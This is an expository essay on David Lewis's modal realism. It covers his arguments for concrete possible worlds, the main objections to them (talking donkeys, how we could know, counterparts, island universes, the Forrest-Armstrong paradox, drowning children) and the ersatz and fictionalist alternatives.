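The problem is in the argument's last step. Fisher's study of Lewis's letters, *David Lewis on Ways Things Might Be* (2024), reviews the replies. Stalnaker objected in 1976 that a way for something to be is a property. The way a table is, for instance, is a property of the table. So the argument shows at most that there are properties the universe could have had, and these might be abstract. Peter van Inwagen similarly argued that a universe can't be identical with a way for a universe to be, any more than Socrates is identical with the way Socrates is.

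Lewis had accepted Stalnaker's criticism by 1979. He still identified ways things could have been with worlds, but he gave a different reason. Someone who already believes in many universes doesn't need to add the ways those universes are as a second set of things. This argument can't persuade anyone who doesn't already believe in the universes.

Fisher concludes that ordinary talk can't settle what "ways things could have been" refers to, and that the answer depends on which theory is best on other grounds. That seems right, because when we say that things could have been otherwise, we think of things being a certain way without asking whether we mean the things or the way. In a 1982 letter to van Inwagen, Lewis accepted a distinction that makes the same point. They agreed that something plays the role of possible worlds in our thinking, but disagreed about what kind of thing it is.

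The letters also show that the argument from ways wasn't what convinced Lewis. In October 1968 he told Quine that until about a year earlier he had thought worlds unacceptable unless they could be reduced to something like sets of sentences. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, counterparts had removed the problem of saying when a thing in one world is identical with a thing in another. Second, he had been thinking about set theory in light of Paul Cohen's proof that its standard axioms leave some basic questions open, and he asked Quine, "what's wrong with worlds that isn't wrong with sets?" He thought worlds were clear enough to use, though not perfectly clear. By 1970 he was telling the philosopher Charles Chastain that if he had to give up either sets or merely possible things, he would give up sets.

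### The argument from usefulness

*On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) argues for modal realism mainly by comparing worlds with sets. Mathematicians believe in sets partly because sets let them interpret numbers, functions and the rest of mathematics without assuming a new kind of object each time. Lewis claimed that worlds do the same for philosophy. He wrote that the hypothesis of many worlds is "serviceable", and he took that as a reason to believe it.

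Lewis used worlds to explain possibility, counterfactuals, the meanings of sentences, the contents of beliefs, and properties, which he took to be sets of things. Suppose that every actual animal with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa. If a property were just the set of actual things that have it, having a heart and having kidneys would be the same property. If we include the animals in other worlds, the sets differ, because some of those animals have hearts but no kidneys.

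Counterfactuals are one of the weaker parts of this case, because convenience is a poor reason to believe that other worlds exist. In the 1986 book, Lewis considered the challenge that our own world determines which other worlds are close to it, so the other worlds seem unnecessary. He agreed that the character of our world makes a counterfactual true, but replied that we can say concisely what that character has to be only by mentioning other worlds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Lewis on possible worlds and the grounds of modality*, compares this to explaining "taller than" by comparing heights in metres, which uses numbers even though numbers don't make anyone tall. Schwarz accepts that for counterfactuals the worlds are only a convenient shortcut, and notes that Lewis himself showed in 1981 how to do without it.

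Lewis had a better reason, which was that his worlds could explain possibility and necessity. We can see that a table is brown, but no observation or test of the table would tell us that it could have been red. Lewis found it mysterious to treat such facts as basic, and he wanted to explain them in terms of facts about what there is. His worlds let him do this because he can define "world" without using "possible". He also doesn't have to separate possible worlds from impossible ones, because there are no impossible ones. If some world contained a swan that was both blue and not blue, there would *be* such a swan, and the theory would contradict itself. Stories and sets of sentences can contradict themselves, so anyone who uses them as worlds has to say which are consistent, and Lewis argued that this relies on an unexplained notion of possibility.

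This is also why Lewis wouldn't settle for the mathematics of possible worlds alone. In his reply to Dana Scott, he wrote that pure model theory, the study of such mathematical structures, can show that an inference fails on some interpretations of the words. But that doesn't explain why the inference fails as we use the words, unless our interpretation is one of those.

Lewis didn't think usefulness was decisive. A useful theory may have hidden drawbacks, and another with fewer drawbacks may be just as useful, so much of the book compares his view with its rivals. But he never questioned the assumption that a simpler and more unified theory is more likely to be true. Bricker, who also believes in concrete worlds, rejects that assumption and thinks the usefulness of such worlds is no evidence that they exist.

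### More things or more kinds of things

Lewis thought that a theory is economical if it assumes few kinds of things, however many things of each kind it assumes. This was his reply to the objection that countless universes seem too much to assume for the sake of a simpler theory. Fisher illustrates the point with electrons. A theory with seventeen electrons is no more economical than one with infinitely many, because the assumption that matters is that electrons exist at all.

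Other worlds don't count against a theory by this standard, because we already believe in one big concrete universe and Lewis asks us to believe in more things of the same kind. A philosopher who replaces them with abstract stand-ins believes in fewer universes but may have to accept a new kind of thing. The electron example favors Lewis, though, because physicists could look for extra electrons in our universe but could not look for other worlds. Lewis also admitted that his view conflicts severely with common sense about how much exists, and that this was a serious disadvantage.

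## What are the objections to treating other worlds as real, and can Lewis answer them?

When Lewis began to defend the reality of other worlds around 1970, many philosophers responded with what he called an "incredulous stare" rather than an argument. In the second chapter of *On the Plurality of Worlds*, he answered eight objections, leaving this one until last.

### The incredulous stare

deRosset (2023), in *Lewis's Argument for Possible Worlds*, turns the stare into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

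1. There could have been talking donkeys.
2. Whatever could have been the case is the case in some possible world.
3. A possible world is a universe like ours.
4. A universe where there are talking donkeys has to contain some.
5. So there are talking donkeys.

Most of us accept the first premise and reject the conclusion. Lewis himself holds the second and third premises, and the fourth is hard to deny. In a 1988 review, the philosopher Nathan Salmon added that Lewis must also believe in tiny purple anthropologists who study us unobserved, and in philosophers who earn more than 37 million dollars a year.

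Lewis accepted the conclusion but denied that it contradicts what people ordinarily mean, since someone who says there are no talking donkeys is talking only about our universe. This answers the objection for ordinary remarks, but not for "There are no talking donkeys, though there could have been" when "there are" covers everything that exists. deRosset thinks that sentence is at least coherent, whereas for Lewis it contradicts itself, because "there could have been" means that some universe contains talking donkeys.

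Lewis didn't rest his case on that reply, because he thought the theory's benefits outweighed its implausibility. Bricker explains that he would have considered this implausibility too great a drawback only if a rival theory gave most of the same benefits without serious drawbacks of its own.

One could reject Lewis's theory and say that facts about what is possible are basic, so nobody needs other universes to explain them. Lewis called this "an abstinence from theorizing". deRosset thinks that remark is one of the silliest things Lewis ever wrote, because Lewis gave no reason why we must explain possibility in other terms. deRosset has a point, because every theory leaves something unexplained, and Lewis's doesn't explain why there are the universes there are.

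deRosset still wouldn't give up possible worlds. Philosophers shouldn't tell zoologists that there are talking donkeys, but they also shouldn't tell the linguists and economists who use possible worlds that there are none. The obvious way out is to keep the worlds and find another account of what they are, such as ersatz worlds.

Lewis gave common sense great weight in other disputes. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024) quotes a passage where he considers philosophers who claim to have proved that motion is unreal, that there are no people, or that it's an open question whether anyone has ever believed anything. Lewis thought it "ever so much more likely" that the argument had gone wrong somewhere. A critic could say the same of his argument for modal realism, which implies that talking donkeys exist in other worlds.

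But anyone who walks across a room has evidence that motion is real, while nobody has evidence of that kind about universes that never affect ours. The common opinion that there are none therefore has very little support, and Lewis can't point to any observation as evidence for them either. Few philosophers have taken his side, and deRosset remarks in *Possible Worlds I* (2009) that nobody except Lewis seems to accept the whole theory.

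### How we could know

The lack of observations leads to a more careful objection:

1. We can know about something only if it affects us in some way.
2. Nothing in another world affects us.
3. So we know nothing about other worlds.
4. If Lewis is right, to know that there could have been blue swans is to know that some world contains them.
5. So if Lewis is right, we don't know that there could have been blue swans.

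But Lewis and his critics agree that we do know it. The objection also applies to counterfactuals, since "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" would be a claim about matches in universes that nobody has seen.

Lewis rejected the first premise because of mathematics. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had pointed out in 1973 that it is hard to explain both what makes a mathematical statement true and how anyone knows it. If numbers are objects outside space and time, we can see what "there is a prime number between 8 and 12" is about, but not how we found out that it is true. Lewis thought this was a problem for theories of knowledge and no reason to doubt mathematics. He argued that we are much surer that mathematicians know things than we are of any philosopher's theory of knowledge, so any theory that requires a causal link for all knowledge is wrong.

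But donkeys, unlike numbers, are concrete things that we learn about by seeing them or hearing from someone who has. Lewis answered that what matters is whether the facts could have been otherwise, not whether the things are concrete or abstract. I have to look in a field to know whether it contains a donkey, because it might have been empty. Lewis held that the range of worlds, like the range of numbers, could not have been different, so there is no alternative for causal contact with other worlds to rule out.

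According to Bricker, Lewis wanted only to show that his theory is no worse off than belief in mathematical objects. This won't persuade people who don't believe in mathematical objects, and a problem remains even for those who do. If I guess that an unproved conjecture is true and happen to be right, I don't know that it's true, even though it couldn't have been false. A mathematician with a proof does know. Lewis needs something that serves the purpose of a proof. Recombination, his principle that duplicates of any things can exist together or apart, partly serves this purpose, since we can infer from it that particular worlds exist. But then we need a reason to believe the principle as a claim about which universes exist, and Lewis's reason is the usefulness of his whole theory.

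Bueno and Shalkowski (2000), in *A Plea for a Modal Realist Epistemology*, object to the step from a theory's usefulness to its truth. A theory with more claims has more chances of being wrong, so it isn't obvious why a rich and useful theory should be more likely to be true. In science, usefulness may be evidence of truth, because electrons affect our instruments and a false theory of them would probably not fit the readings so well. Lewis can't say this about other worlds, because they don't affect anything here.

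They also think that the comparison with mathematics relies on an ambiguity. Mathematicians clearly know their axioms, can prove theorems from them and can solve equations. Whether this is knowledge of objects outside space and time is a philosophical question on which experts disagree. Lewis can be confident about the uncontroversial claim, but his comparison depends on the disputed one. This seems right, and the same distinction applies to possibility. We can be certain that there could have been blue swans without knowing whether that certainty concerns other universes.

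In *Concrete Possible Worlds*, Bricker suggests that we reach other worlds through thought and language. We describe a way things might have been, and some world fits the description. But a description doesn't guarantee that anything fits it. Nineteenth-century astronomers described a planet, Vulcan, inside the orbit of Mercury, and no such planet existed. In *Island Universes and the Analysis of Modality*, Bricker (2013) finds it incoherent to hold, as Lewis does, both that other worlds are the same kind of thing as ours and that we can know they exist without any experience of them. He proposes instead that merely possible worlds are a different kind of thing from the physical universe. That makes them more like numbers, but it gives up Lewis's claim that they differ from our world only in what goes on in them.

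The objection doesn't prove that we couldn't know about other worlds, because its first premise is doubtful. But it leaves Lewis without a good account of how we do know about them. We use what we know about matches in this universe to judge that the match would have lit, and he would have agreed. He then has to explain why evidence from this universe alone should be a reliable guide to what happens in other worlds.

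Lewis also answered the charge that his worlds would undermine what we know about our own. If he is right, some people have had exactly our experiences so far but will soon see the laws of nature seem to break down, so why should we expect to be luckier? He replied that we already knew our evidence was compatible with such a breakdown. Everyone who reasons from past to future accepts that risk, and it isn't clear why the risk should grow if the breakdown happens to somebody in another universe.

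### Socrates and the man in New York

Lewis held that "Socrates could have been a politician" is true because a counterpart of Socrates in another world, meaning someone there who resembles him closely enough, is a politician. Salmon objected that the counterpart's career is irrelevant. Whether Socrates could have gone into politics is a fact about Socrates, so it can't depend on what a different man does in a place with no connection to Socrates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Problems for Concretism* illustrates the objection with someone in New York who resembles Socrates. Nobody thinks that what happens to this man settles what could have happened to Socrates, and putting the man in another universe doesn't seem to change that.

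Kripke had made a similar objection, using the example of Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 American presidential election. When Humphrey thinks "I could have won", he is thinking about himself. Kripke said Humphrey couldn't care less whether somebody else, however similar, wins in another world.

Lewis agreed that Humphrey is thinking about himself. For Lewis, Humphrey himself could have won, and this consists in his having a counterpart who wins. Humphrey can care that he could have won without having heard of counterparts, just as someone can care about the temperature without having heard of molecules. Lewis added that his rivals are in the same position. If a possible world is something abstract, like a very long story in which Humphrey wins, the story contains something that stands for Humphrey, not the man himself.

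Socrates also matters more in Lewis's account than Salmon's objection suggests. Whether a man in another world is a counterpart of Socrates depends on what Socrates is like. And since Lewis thought the range of worlds could not have been different, any difference in what Socrates and Plato could have done has to come from a difference between the two men.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the objection arguably begs the question, because Lewis's theory is precisely that counterparts settle what is possible. Strong intuitions count against a theory, but a theory that explains enough can outweigh them. deRosset, in *Possible Worlds I*, also wants a reason to think the explaining facts are relevant. A good explanation usually makes their relevance plain. For example, water's density obviously depends on how closely its hydrogen and oxygen atoms pack, because those atoms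 carry its mass. Temperature is less obvious, because nothing about moving molecules looks like warmth. Physicists accept that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules' motion because, with a few further assumptions, they can derive from this the gas law they had already observed, which shows that the motion is relevant.

To do the same, Lewis would need a description of the universes that doesn't use the word "possible" and that predicts exactly what is possible. He tried to provide one with recombination, but it doesn't cover every possibility. deRosset gives the example of a particle just like a proton except that it has the mass of two electrons. If no universe already contains such a particle to copy, recombination doesn't supply one.

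The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misunderstanding. Lewis held that every possibility has its world, and he offered recombination to convey how rich the collection of worlds is, not to generate it. This answers the complaint that some worlds are missing, but it abandons the parallel with temperature. Physicists found that molecules obeying Newton's laws would produce the gas law, rather than stipulating that molecules behave however the gas law requires. Lewis has shown that facts about counterparts *could* be what possibility consists in, but he has given much less reason to think that they are.

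### Island universes

Reality might have consisted of two separate universes, with no distance between them in space or time and no effect of either on the other. Philosophers call these island universes. Most people would allow that they are possible, even if they doubt that any exist, but Lewis can't:

1. There could have been two island universes.
2. Whatever could have been the case is the case in some world.
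3. Every part of a world lies at some distance, in space or time, from every other part.
4. So no world contains two island universes, and there couldn't have been two after all.

Lewis kept the second and third premises, which are central to his theory, and gave up the first. He admitted "some inclination" to believe it, but said it was not central to our thinking about possibility and so was "negotiable". He also offered substitutes, such as the possibility of one big world with an extra dimension, in which many smaller universes lie apart like a stack of sheets.

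Bricker doesn't object to the stack but thinks it changes the subject. If someone asks whether space could be curved, saying that a curved space could sit inside a larger flat one doesn't answer the question. He then argues that Lewis's own principles should lead Lewis to accept island universes. His argument starts from what he calls the principle of solitude, that anything could exist by itself. He imagines God looking over the possible worlds before creating anything and liking only Leibniz. God could then create a duplicate of Leibniz and nothing else.

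Next, Bricker takes a world whose regions are connected only through their neighbours, like the links of a chain. The two end links are some distance apart only because of the links between them. By the principle of solitude, a duplicate of the two end links could exist without anything else. Without the middle links, the duplicated ends would have no distance relation to each other, so they would be island universes.

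Lewis could reject the principle of solitude, because his own principle is weaker. It implies that a red ball could exist without this green cube, but not directly that the ball could exist without anything else at all. Bricker asks, however, where Lewis would stop. Surely the ball could exist without anything green, then without anything else coloured, then without anything else that takes up space. It's hard to find a principled place to stop before the ball is alone.

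Bricker also considers arguments from physics, and finds them less convincing. Some physicists have proposed that our universe is one in a series of big bangs, or one of many fluctuations in a vacuum. But the series has an order in time, and the fluctuations share the vacuum, so these aren't island universes. General relativity gives a better argument. One solution of Einstein's equations describes two separate regions of space briefly joined by a tunnel, called a wormhole. If the regions had been different in the right way, presumably no tunnel would have formed, and they would have had no connection. Lewis gave an argument of this kind in 1992 and said that it "much strengthened" the intuitive case for island universes, but he didn't say how his theory could accommodate them.

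That argument contains a counterfactual, so the objection also affects Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which his worlds were supposed to support. If no world contains island universes, then on his rule any counterfactual that begins "If there had been two island universes" is trivially true, including "If there had been two island universes, there would have been only one."

Bricker's solution is to change the second premise so that something is possible if it is true of one world or of several worlds taken together. Two worlds taken together are two island universes, so island universes are possible. Lewis could adopt this change, but he still couldn't allow that our own reality might include an island we will never reach. He defined the actual world as everything at some distance from us, so any such island would be merely possible.

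Bricker concludes that being actual can't be a matter of where one is, and that there must be an absolute difference between actual and merely possible things. This brings back the question of how I know that I'm not a merely possible person, which Lewis's account of "actual" was meant to settle. Bricker replies that I just know it, as I know that I'm not a set. Lewis would not have been satisfied with this reply, but he had no good answer to the island universes objection either. That objection is probably the strongest one to his definition of a world.

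### Forrest and Armstrong's paradox

In 1984 the philosophers Peter Forrest and David Armstrong argued that recombination contradicts itself if it has no limits. Their argument can go like this:

1. Suppose that, for any collection of worlds, some single world contains separate duplicates of them all. Apply this to the collection of *all* the worlds. Call the result the big world.
2. Let *k* be the number of electrons in the big world.
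3. Pick out any of these electrons, from a single one up to the whole lot. By recombination, some world contains duplicates of the electrons you picked and no other electrons. There are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to pick, so there are 2ᵏ − 1 such worlds.
4. The big world contains a separate duplicate of each of those worlds, and each has at least one electron in it. So the big world contains at least 2ᵏ − 1 electrons.
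5. But 2ᵏ − 1 is larger than *k* for any number above one. This holds for infinite numbers too, as the mathematician Georg Cantor's work implies. So the big world contains more electrons than it contains, which is impossible.

For example, we can pick three singles, three pairs and one trio from three electrons. That makes seven worlds with twelve electrons in total, so a big world with three electrons would have to contain at least twelve.

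Lewis rejected the first step, that there is a big world containing duplicates of all the worlds. Because of the paradox, he limited the size of a spacetime, and the duplicates wouldn't all fit within that limit.

This avoids the contradiction, but the limit looks ad hoc, since nothing else in Lewis's theory determines what it is or explains why it isn't larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the limit contradicts the plausible claim that for any number, however large, there could have been that many things. In *Concrete Possible Worlds*, Bricker observes that if two things are too big to share a world, the existence of one necessarily excludes the other. Lewis's principle was supposed to express the idea that separate things don't constrain each other in this way.

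The philosopher Daniel Nolan proposed a different solution in *Recombination unbound* (1996): leave recombination unlimited and accept that there are too many worlds to form a set. There would then be no definite number of worlds for the big world to copy. Mathematicians already accept that there are too many sets to form a set, because a set of all sets leads to contradictions. But Nolan's solution creates a problem for the rest of Lewis's philosophy, which relies heavily on sets of worlds. Lewis took a proposition to be the set of worlds where it is true, so a necessary truth is the set of all worlds. If there is no such set, there are no necessary truths in his sense.

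Bricker returned to the argument in *All Worlds in One* (2020). He finds a gap in Lewis's presentation of it and argues that no plausible version of recombination can fill the gap, but that other plausible principles about which worlds there are can. He concludes that unlimited recombination must be rejected. Like Nolan, he also thinks there are too many worlds to form a set. Lewis's limit on size may not have protected his theory anyway. Nolan (2023) notes that Lewis's 1991 theory of classes implies more partless things than any set could contain, although his 1986 theory says that all possible things form a set.

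Part of the difficulty is Lewis's idea that there are "no gaps in logical space". *Possible Patterns* (Russell and Hawthorne 2017) compares two natural ways of making this precise. One is that any pattern of things and properties is possible. The other is that a single world can contain as many copies as we like of things from any worlds. These two principles conflict, so anyone who wants a full stock of possibilities has to choose between them.

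David Kaplan's paradox arises for anyone who treats propositions as sets of worlds, whatever they take worlds to be, so it gives no special reason to doubt that worlds are concrete. Suppose that, for each proposition, there could have been a moment when it was the only thing anybody was thinking. Then there are at least as many worlds as propositions. But a collection always has more subsets than members, so there are more sets of worlds, and so more propositions, than worlds. Lewis replied that some sets of worlds are not possible objects of thought, which is plausible because most infinite sets follow no rule that a person could grasp.

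Little of this affects everyday counterfactuals. To decide what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button, we need only worlds about as big as ours, and we never need to collect all the worlds together. The paradox threatens Lewis's claim to have explained possibility in general. He can defend that claim, but he has to accept an arbitrary limit.

### Drowning children

The last objection is moral. The philosopher Robert Adams raised it in 1974, when he asked what would be wrong with bringing about evils if they will occur in some other possible world anyway. We can spell out the reasoning like this:

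1. If Lewis is right, every evil that could happen does happen to somebody somewhere, whatever I do.
2. So nothing I do changes the total amount of good and evil.
3. If nothing I do changes the total, I have no moral reason to prevent an evil.
4. But I do have a moral reason to prevent evils, so Lewis is wrong.

Lewis accepted the first two premises and rejected the third. In his view the range of worlds couldn't have been different, so it's futile to want the whole collection to be better. This is a problem for utilitarians who think morality consists only of increasing the total good, no matter whose it is or where, but ordinary morality isn't only about the total. Bricker separates two strands in Lewis's reply. First, we may care especially about people who stand in some relation to us, as everyone in our world does. Second, my causing an evil is different from the evil existing, so my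 counterpart's good deeds don't excuse my bad ones.

Miller (2006), in *Morality in a branching universe*, gives a related reason, which is that we have duties to people only if they exist and our actions can affect them. People in Lewis's other worlds exist, but we can't affect them. Miller contrasts this with Storrs McCall's theory that our own universe branches into many real futures, which vanish one by one as time passes. People on those branches are causally connected to us, so Miller argues that the theory would give us a duty to have children, because the possible children already exist and would vanish if we didn't have them.

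In 2003 the philosopher Mark Heller illustrated the objection with a story. Roz is on Earth, where a child called Righty is drowning, and only Roz can save her. On a distant planet another child, Lefty, is drowning, and only Lisa can save him. An electron in Roz's brain is linked to one in Lisa's so that exactly one of the women will choose to rescue the child near her. One child will therefore live and one will die, whatever Roz decides. Heller thinks Roz may have no clear duty to save Righty. If modal realism is true, he argues, we are always in Roz's position, because for everyone who makes a rescue there is a counterpart who doesn't. But we plainly have a duty to save drowning children, so he concludes that modal realism is false.

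Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, replies that Heller has described two parts of the actual universe, not two possible worlds. For Lewis, saying that something happens in another world just means that it could have happened. If I don't save the child, "my counterpart saves the child" means "I could have saved the child". That is why I deserve blame, since nobody blames a person for failing to do what they couldn't have done. Cresswell adds that we can state a theory of duty without deciding what worlds are. On one such theory, I ought to save the child if some world open to me where I save her is better than any where I don't. This theory ranks my options without considering the total value across all worlds.

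Cresswell is right about how Lewis understood "could have", but the reply may not reassure everyone. If "I could have saved the child" means that somebody in another universe saves a child, then that child is as real as the one in front of me, and explaining what the sentence means doesn't change that. Cresswell concedes that if Lewis can't distinguish other possible worlds from remote parts of the actual one, his theory is doomed from the start. In that case Bricker's complaint about "actual" has already defeated the theory, and the moral argument adds nothing.

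Cresswell also applies this reasoning to the view that only our world is concrete and all the others are abstract. Suppose that on a dry day we say, "If it were raining, Ann should bring in the washing." To evaluate this counterfactual, we consider a world where it rains. If Ann leaves the washing out in that world, there is another world where she brings it in, and the two worlds are equally real, since both are abstract. By Adams's reasoning, Ann then has no duty in the rainy world, so the counterfactual is false. The same reasoning would make every counterfactual about what somebody ought to do false. Since Adams's argument would also count against Lewis's rivals, it is hardly a special reason to reject Lewis.

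The philosopher Bob Fischer gave a more conciliatory reply in 2017. When we say what someone ought to do, we normally leave out people in other worlds, as we do when we say what exists. In that sense, common sense is correct that it is wrong to let the child drown. If we counted everybody in every world, Heller might be right that either choice is permissible. Fischer thinks we rarely if ever have a reason to count people in other worlds, so we needn't care much that common sense goes wrong when we do. On this reply, the moral objection is a case of the incredulous stare, just as troubling as the talking donkeys.

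Heller still has an answer to anyone who appeals to causes. He says it matters that the other child will inevitably drown if I make the rescue, whether or not my rescue *causes* the drowning. Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, notes that philosophers have already debated this point over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that contains $1,000. A perfectly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if you were going to take it alone, and nothing if you were going to take both. Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off whatever is in the closed one, yet the people who take only the closed box end up with a million.

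Lewis favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as do most philosophers who have written on it, because the money is already in place and your choice is only evidence of what the predictor did. Hill argues that a drowning child puts a modal realist in the same situation. I can't affect my counterpart's decision, just as I can't affect the contents of the closed box. If my counterpart saves a child and I do too, two children live instead of one. If my counterpart doesn't and I do, one lives instead of none. So I do better by saving the child in either case, even though doing so is evidence that my counterpart won't. Heller's remark about inevitability resembles an argument for taking only the closed box, a kind of argument Lewis had already rejected. Hill, who is undecided about Newcomb's problem, claims only that people who would take both boxes can answer Heller in this way.

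The parallel is ingenious, but it is hard to reconcile with Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. Hill's argument requires that if I saved the child, no child who would otherwise have lived would drown in any world. Under Lewis's rule, this claim depends on what happens in the closest single world where I save the child. No single world contains all the others, so the rule can't establish the claim. Hill therefore adds impossible worlds, built from sets of propositions, and extends Lewis's closeness ranking to include them.

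This elaborate argument defends a claim that Lewis did not need. He thought that the whole collection of worlds could not have been different, and if so, no rescue adds a life to the total. His own reply to Adams requires only that I can cause this child to live, and that I would be to blame for letting her drown.

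## Can possible worlds be used without believing that they exist?

Gideon Rosen writes in *A Problem For Fictionalism About Possible Worlds* that some philosophers who talk about possible worlds "even believe what they say," and Lewis was one of them. According to Bricker (2014) in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis claimed that worlds provide a "paradise for philosophers" because anyone who accepts them can leave fewer notions unexplained. Lewis titled his chapter on alternatives to his view "Paradise on the Cheap?"

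Lewis's rule for counterfactuals doesn't require other universes to exist, since it works for any collection of worlds ordered by closeness. Take "If I had struck the match, it would have lit", where the match is dry and I never strike it. For Lewis, this is true partly because there is another universe where someone very like me strikes a match and it lights. His rivals keep the rule but replace the universe with an ersatz world, such as a set of sentences.

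### Sets of sentences

Rudolf Carnap proposed an early substitute in 1947, in which a world is a set of sentences that could all be true together and that includes, for every sentence, either that sentence or its denial. The set that contains only truths stands in for the actual world. The match counterfactual is true if some set containing "I strike the match" and "The match lights" is closer to the set of truths than any set containing "I strike the match" and "The match doesn't light".

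The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* points out that these sets must contain sentence types, which are abstract patterns, because people have only ever spoken or written finitely many sentences. But no ordinary language has a name for everything. One remedy is a language in which each thing is its own name. Lewis called such a language Lagadonian, after the academy of Lagado in *Gulliver's Travels*, whose professors want people to carry around the things they talk about.

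Lewis's main objection concerns the condition that the sentences could all be true together. Formal logic excludes a set containing both "The match lights" and "The match doesn't light". But it doesn't exclude a set that describes every atom in the match behaving exactly as atoms do in a flame and also contains "There is no flame", because no rule of logic connects descriptions of atoms with the word "flame". If that set counted as a world, it would be at least as close to the truth as the set where the match lights properly, since in fact there is no flame. The counterfactual would then be false. We could add an axiom linking atoms to flames, but we would have to choose axioms that couldn't have been false, and Lewis wanted to explain what words like "couldn't" mean.

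This matters less to someone who only wants a theory of counterfactuals. Goodman's account was circular because it explained counterfactuals by other counterfactuals. Treating worlds as sets of sentences relies on the notion of possibility instead, so Lewis's rule still explains counterfactuals in terms of something else. Pruss (2001), in *The Actual and the Possible*, adds that failing to explain possibility is a drawback only if someone else has explained it, and he finds Lewis's explanation too paradoxical to accept.

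Treating worlds as sets of sentences also causes trouble with properties that don't exist in our universe. Suppose there could have been two such properties, and they could have swapped roles. Because we have no names for them, the same sentences describe both possibilities. Sider (2002), in *The Ersatz Pluriverse*, responds by describing all the worlds in a single sentence. That sentence can begin "there are two properties, X and Y", and go on to describe one world where X plays the first role and another where Y does. The problem is serious for a general theory of possibility, but counterfactuals about matches and buttons don't depend on solving it.

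### Propositions

In 1974 Robert Adams and Alvin Plantinga built possible worlds from abstract things that don't belong to any language. Adams used propositions, which are what sentences in different languages express when they mean the same thing. His "world-story" is a set containing one proposition from every contradictory pair, and its members could all be true together. On his account, the match counterfactual is true if some world-story in which I strike the match and it lights is close enough to the one whose propositions are all true. Plantinga used complete possible states of affairs instead of propositions.

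Stalnaker (1976), in *Possible Worlds*, notes that Adams leaves the notions of proposition, possibility and contradictory undefined. Lewis made a similar complaint in 1975, in the reply to Dana Scott that Loewer and Schaffer published. He called Adams's worlds "books" and said that using them to explain possibility is circular.

Lewis had also found it incredible that the actual world, with its donkeys and stars, could be a set of propositions. Adams and others persuaded him that this objection wasn't decisive, because their view can distinguish the universe we live in from the book that describes it correctly, and count only the book as a possible world. Lewis still preferred his own theory, but he admitted that he had "no knock-down argument" against theirs. He guessed that books could largely replace his universes in explaining claims such as "there could have been blue swans", but not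 claims about what a particular person could have been.

### Properties the universe could have had

Stalnaker divided Lewis's view into four claims: other worlds exist, they are the same kind of thing as our universe, "actual" works like "here", and worlds can't be reduced to anything more basic. He rejected only the second. For Stalnaker, a world is a way things might have been, which is a property. There is probably a way of arranging the furniture in your room that nobody has tried, and it exists even though no room has that arrangement. Similarly, being a universe where I strike the match and it lights is a property that our universe happens to lack.

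Stalnaker thought we had to exclude Lewis's other universes, because "the actual world" is just another name for reality, and nothing exists outside reality. Lewis would have replied that the phrase is indexical and refers only to the part of reality we live in. But Stalnaker is right that "actual" can be indexical even if there are no other universes. He compares it with "now", which can be indexical even if the past exists only in memory.

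Stalnaker also reversed Adams's order of explanation by defining propositions as sets of worlds. He showed that the two theories become the same if Adams accepts two assumptions. The first is that for any set of propositions there is a proposition that is true exactly when they all are. The second is that propositions are identical if they necessarily have the same truth value. The second assumption oddly implies that "two plus two is four" and "either the match lit or it didn't" express the same proposition, because both are true in every world. Yet a child could surely believe one without having thought about the other. Stalnaker knew about this problem and thought he could explain it away.

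Lewis's best-known charge against abstract worlds is that they represent by magic. The words "the match lights" represent a match lighting because of how people use them, and a picture of it does so by looking like it. It is much less clear how an abstract world with no parts could represent anything. Lewis gave the name "selection" to whatever relation holds between the concrete universe and the abstract things that fit it, and he argued that we can't understand this relation:

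- Perhaps selection depends only on what the two things are like in themselves, as being taller than someone does. Then to understand it we would have to know what abstract worlds are like in themselves, and nobody has ever encountered one.
- Perhaps it doesn't depend on this, as the distance between two people doesn't. Then it's a mystery why a universe where the match lights *must* select some of these worlds and not others.

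Denby replies in *In Defence of Magical Ersatzism* (2006) that the first difficulty is part of a general problem about how we understand any term whose meaning our evidence leaves open, and that Lewis gives no compelling reason to find the second option unintelligible. Nolan calls Lewis's arguments here "notoriously puzzling". Fisher, in *On Lewis Against Magic*, thinks that critics have missed a broader objection about method. Lewis distrusted any theory that requires necessary connections between separate things, or basic notions that we could grasp only by magic.

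The charge is weaker if we need propositions anyway. Pruss points out that philosophers use them to explain what people believe and what a translation preserves, so the relation of representation wasn't invented to save possible worlds. But he also objects that the match could have lit because it was dry and had the capacity to burn. Facts about a property that nothing has, or about a set of propositions, seem as irrelevant to that possibility as the career of Socrates's counterpart seemed to Salmon. It also looks like a coincidence that the abstract facts always agree with what matches can do, since abstract things have no effect on matches.

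Counterfactuals depend on how close other worlds are to ours, and closeness is harder to explain if those worlds are abstract. Two universes can resemble each other as two cities do, but abstract worlds have to be close in some other way. If we call an abstract world close to ours when a universe that fitted it would be very like ours, we are using a counterfactual, which leads back into Goodman's circle. If worlds are sets of sentences, we can avoid the circle by checking where two sets contain the same descriptions of the same places and times. Stalnaker, who takes worlds to be properties, could point out that scarlet is closer to crimson than to blue, whether or not anything is scarlet. If worlds have no parts and no known nature, we have nothing to compare.

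### Worlds as a useful story

In 1990 Rosen suggested treating possible worlds as we treat Sherlock Holmes. "There is a brilliant detective at 221B Baker Street" is false, but it's true that *according to Conan Doyle's stories* there is one. Likewise, there is no world with blue swans, but according to Lewis's theory there is. Rosen's recipe is:

P if and only if, according to the story of possible worlds, P*

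P* is Lewis's translation of P into talk of worlds. Rosen treats only the worlds as fictional, so he still takes "there could have been blue swans" to be literally true.

Lewis's book doesn't mention my match, so Rosen adds to the story an encyclopedia of the ordinary facts about our universe. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" is then true if, according to the enlarged story, some world where I strike it and it lights is closer to ours than any where I strike it and it doesn't. Lewis had trouble explaining how we know what happens in other universes, but Rosen only has to explain how we know what is true in a story.

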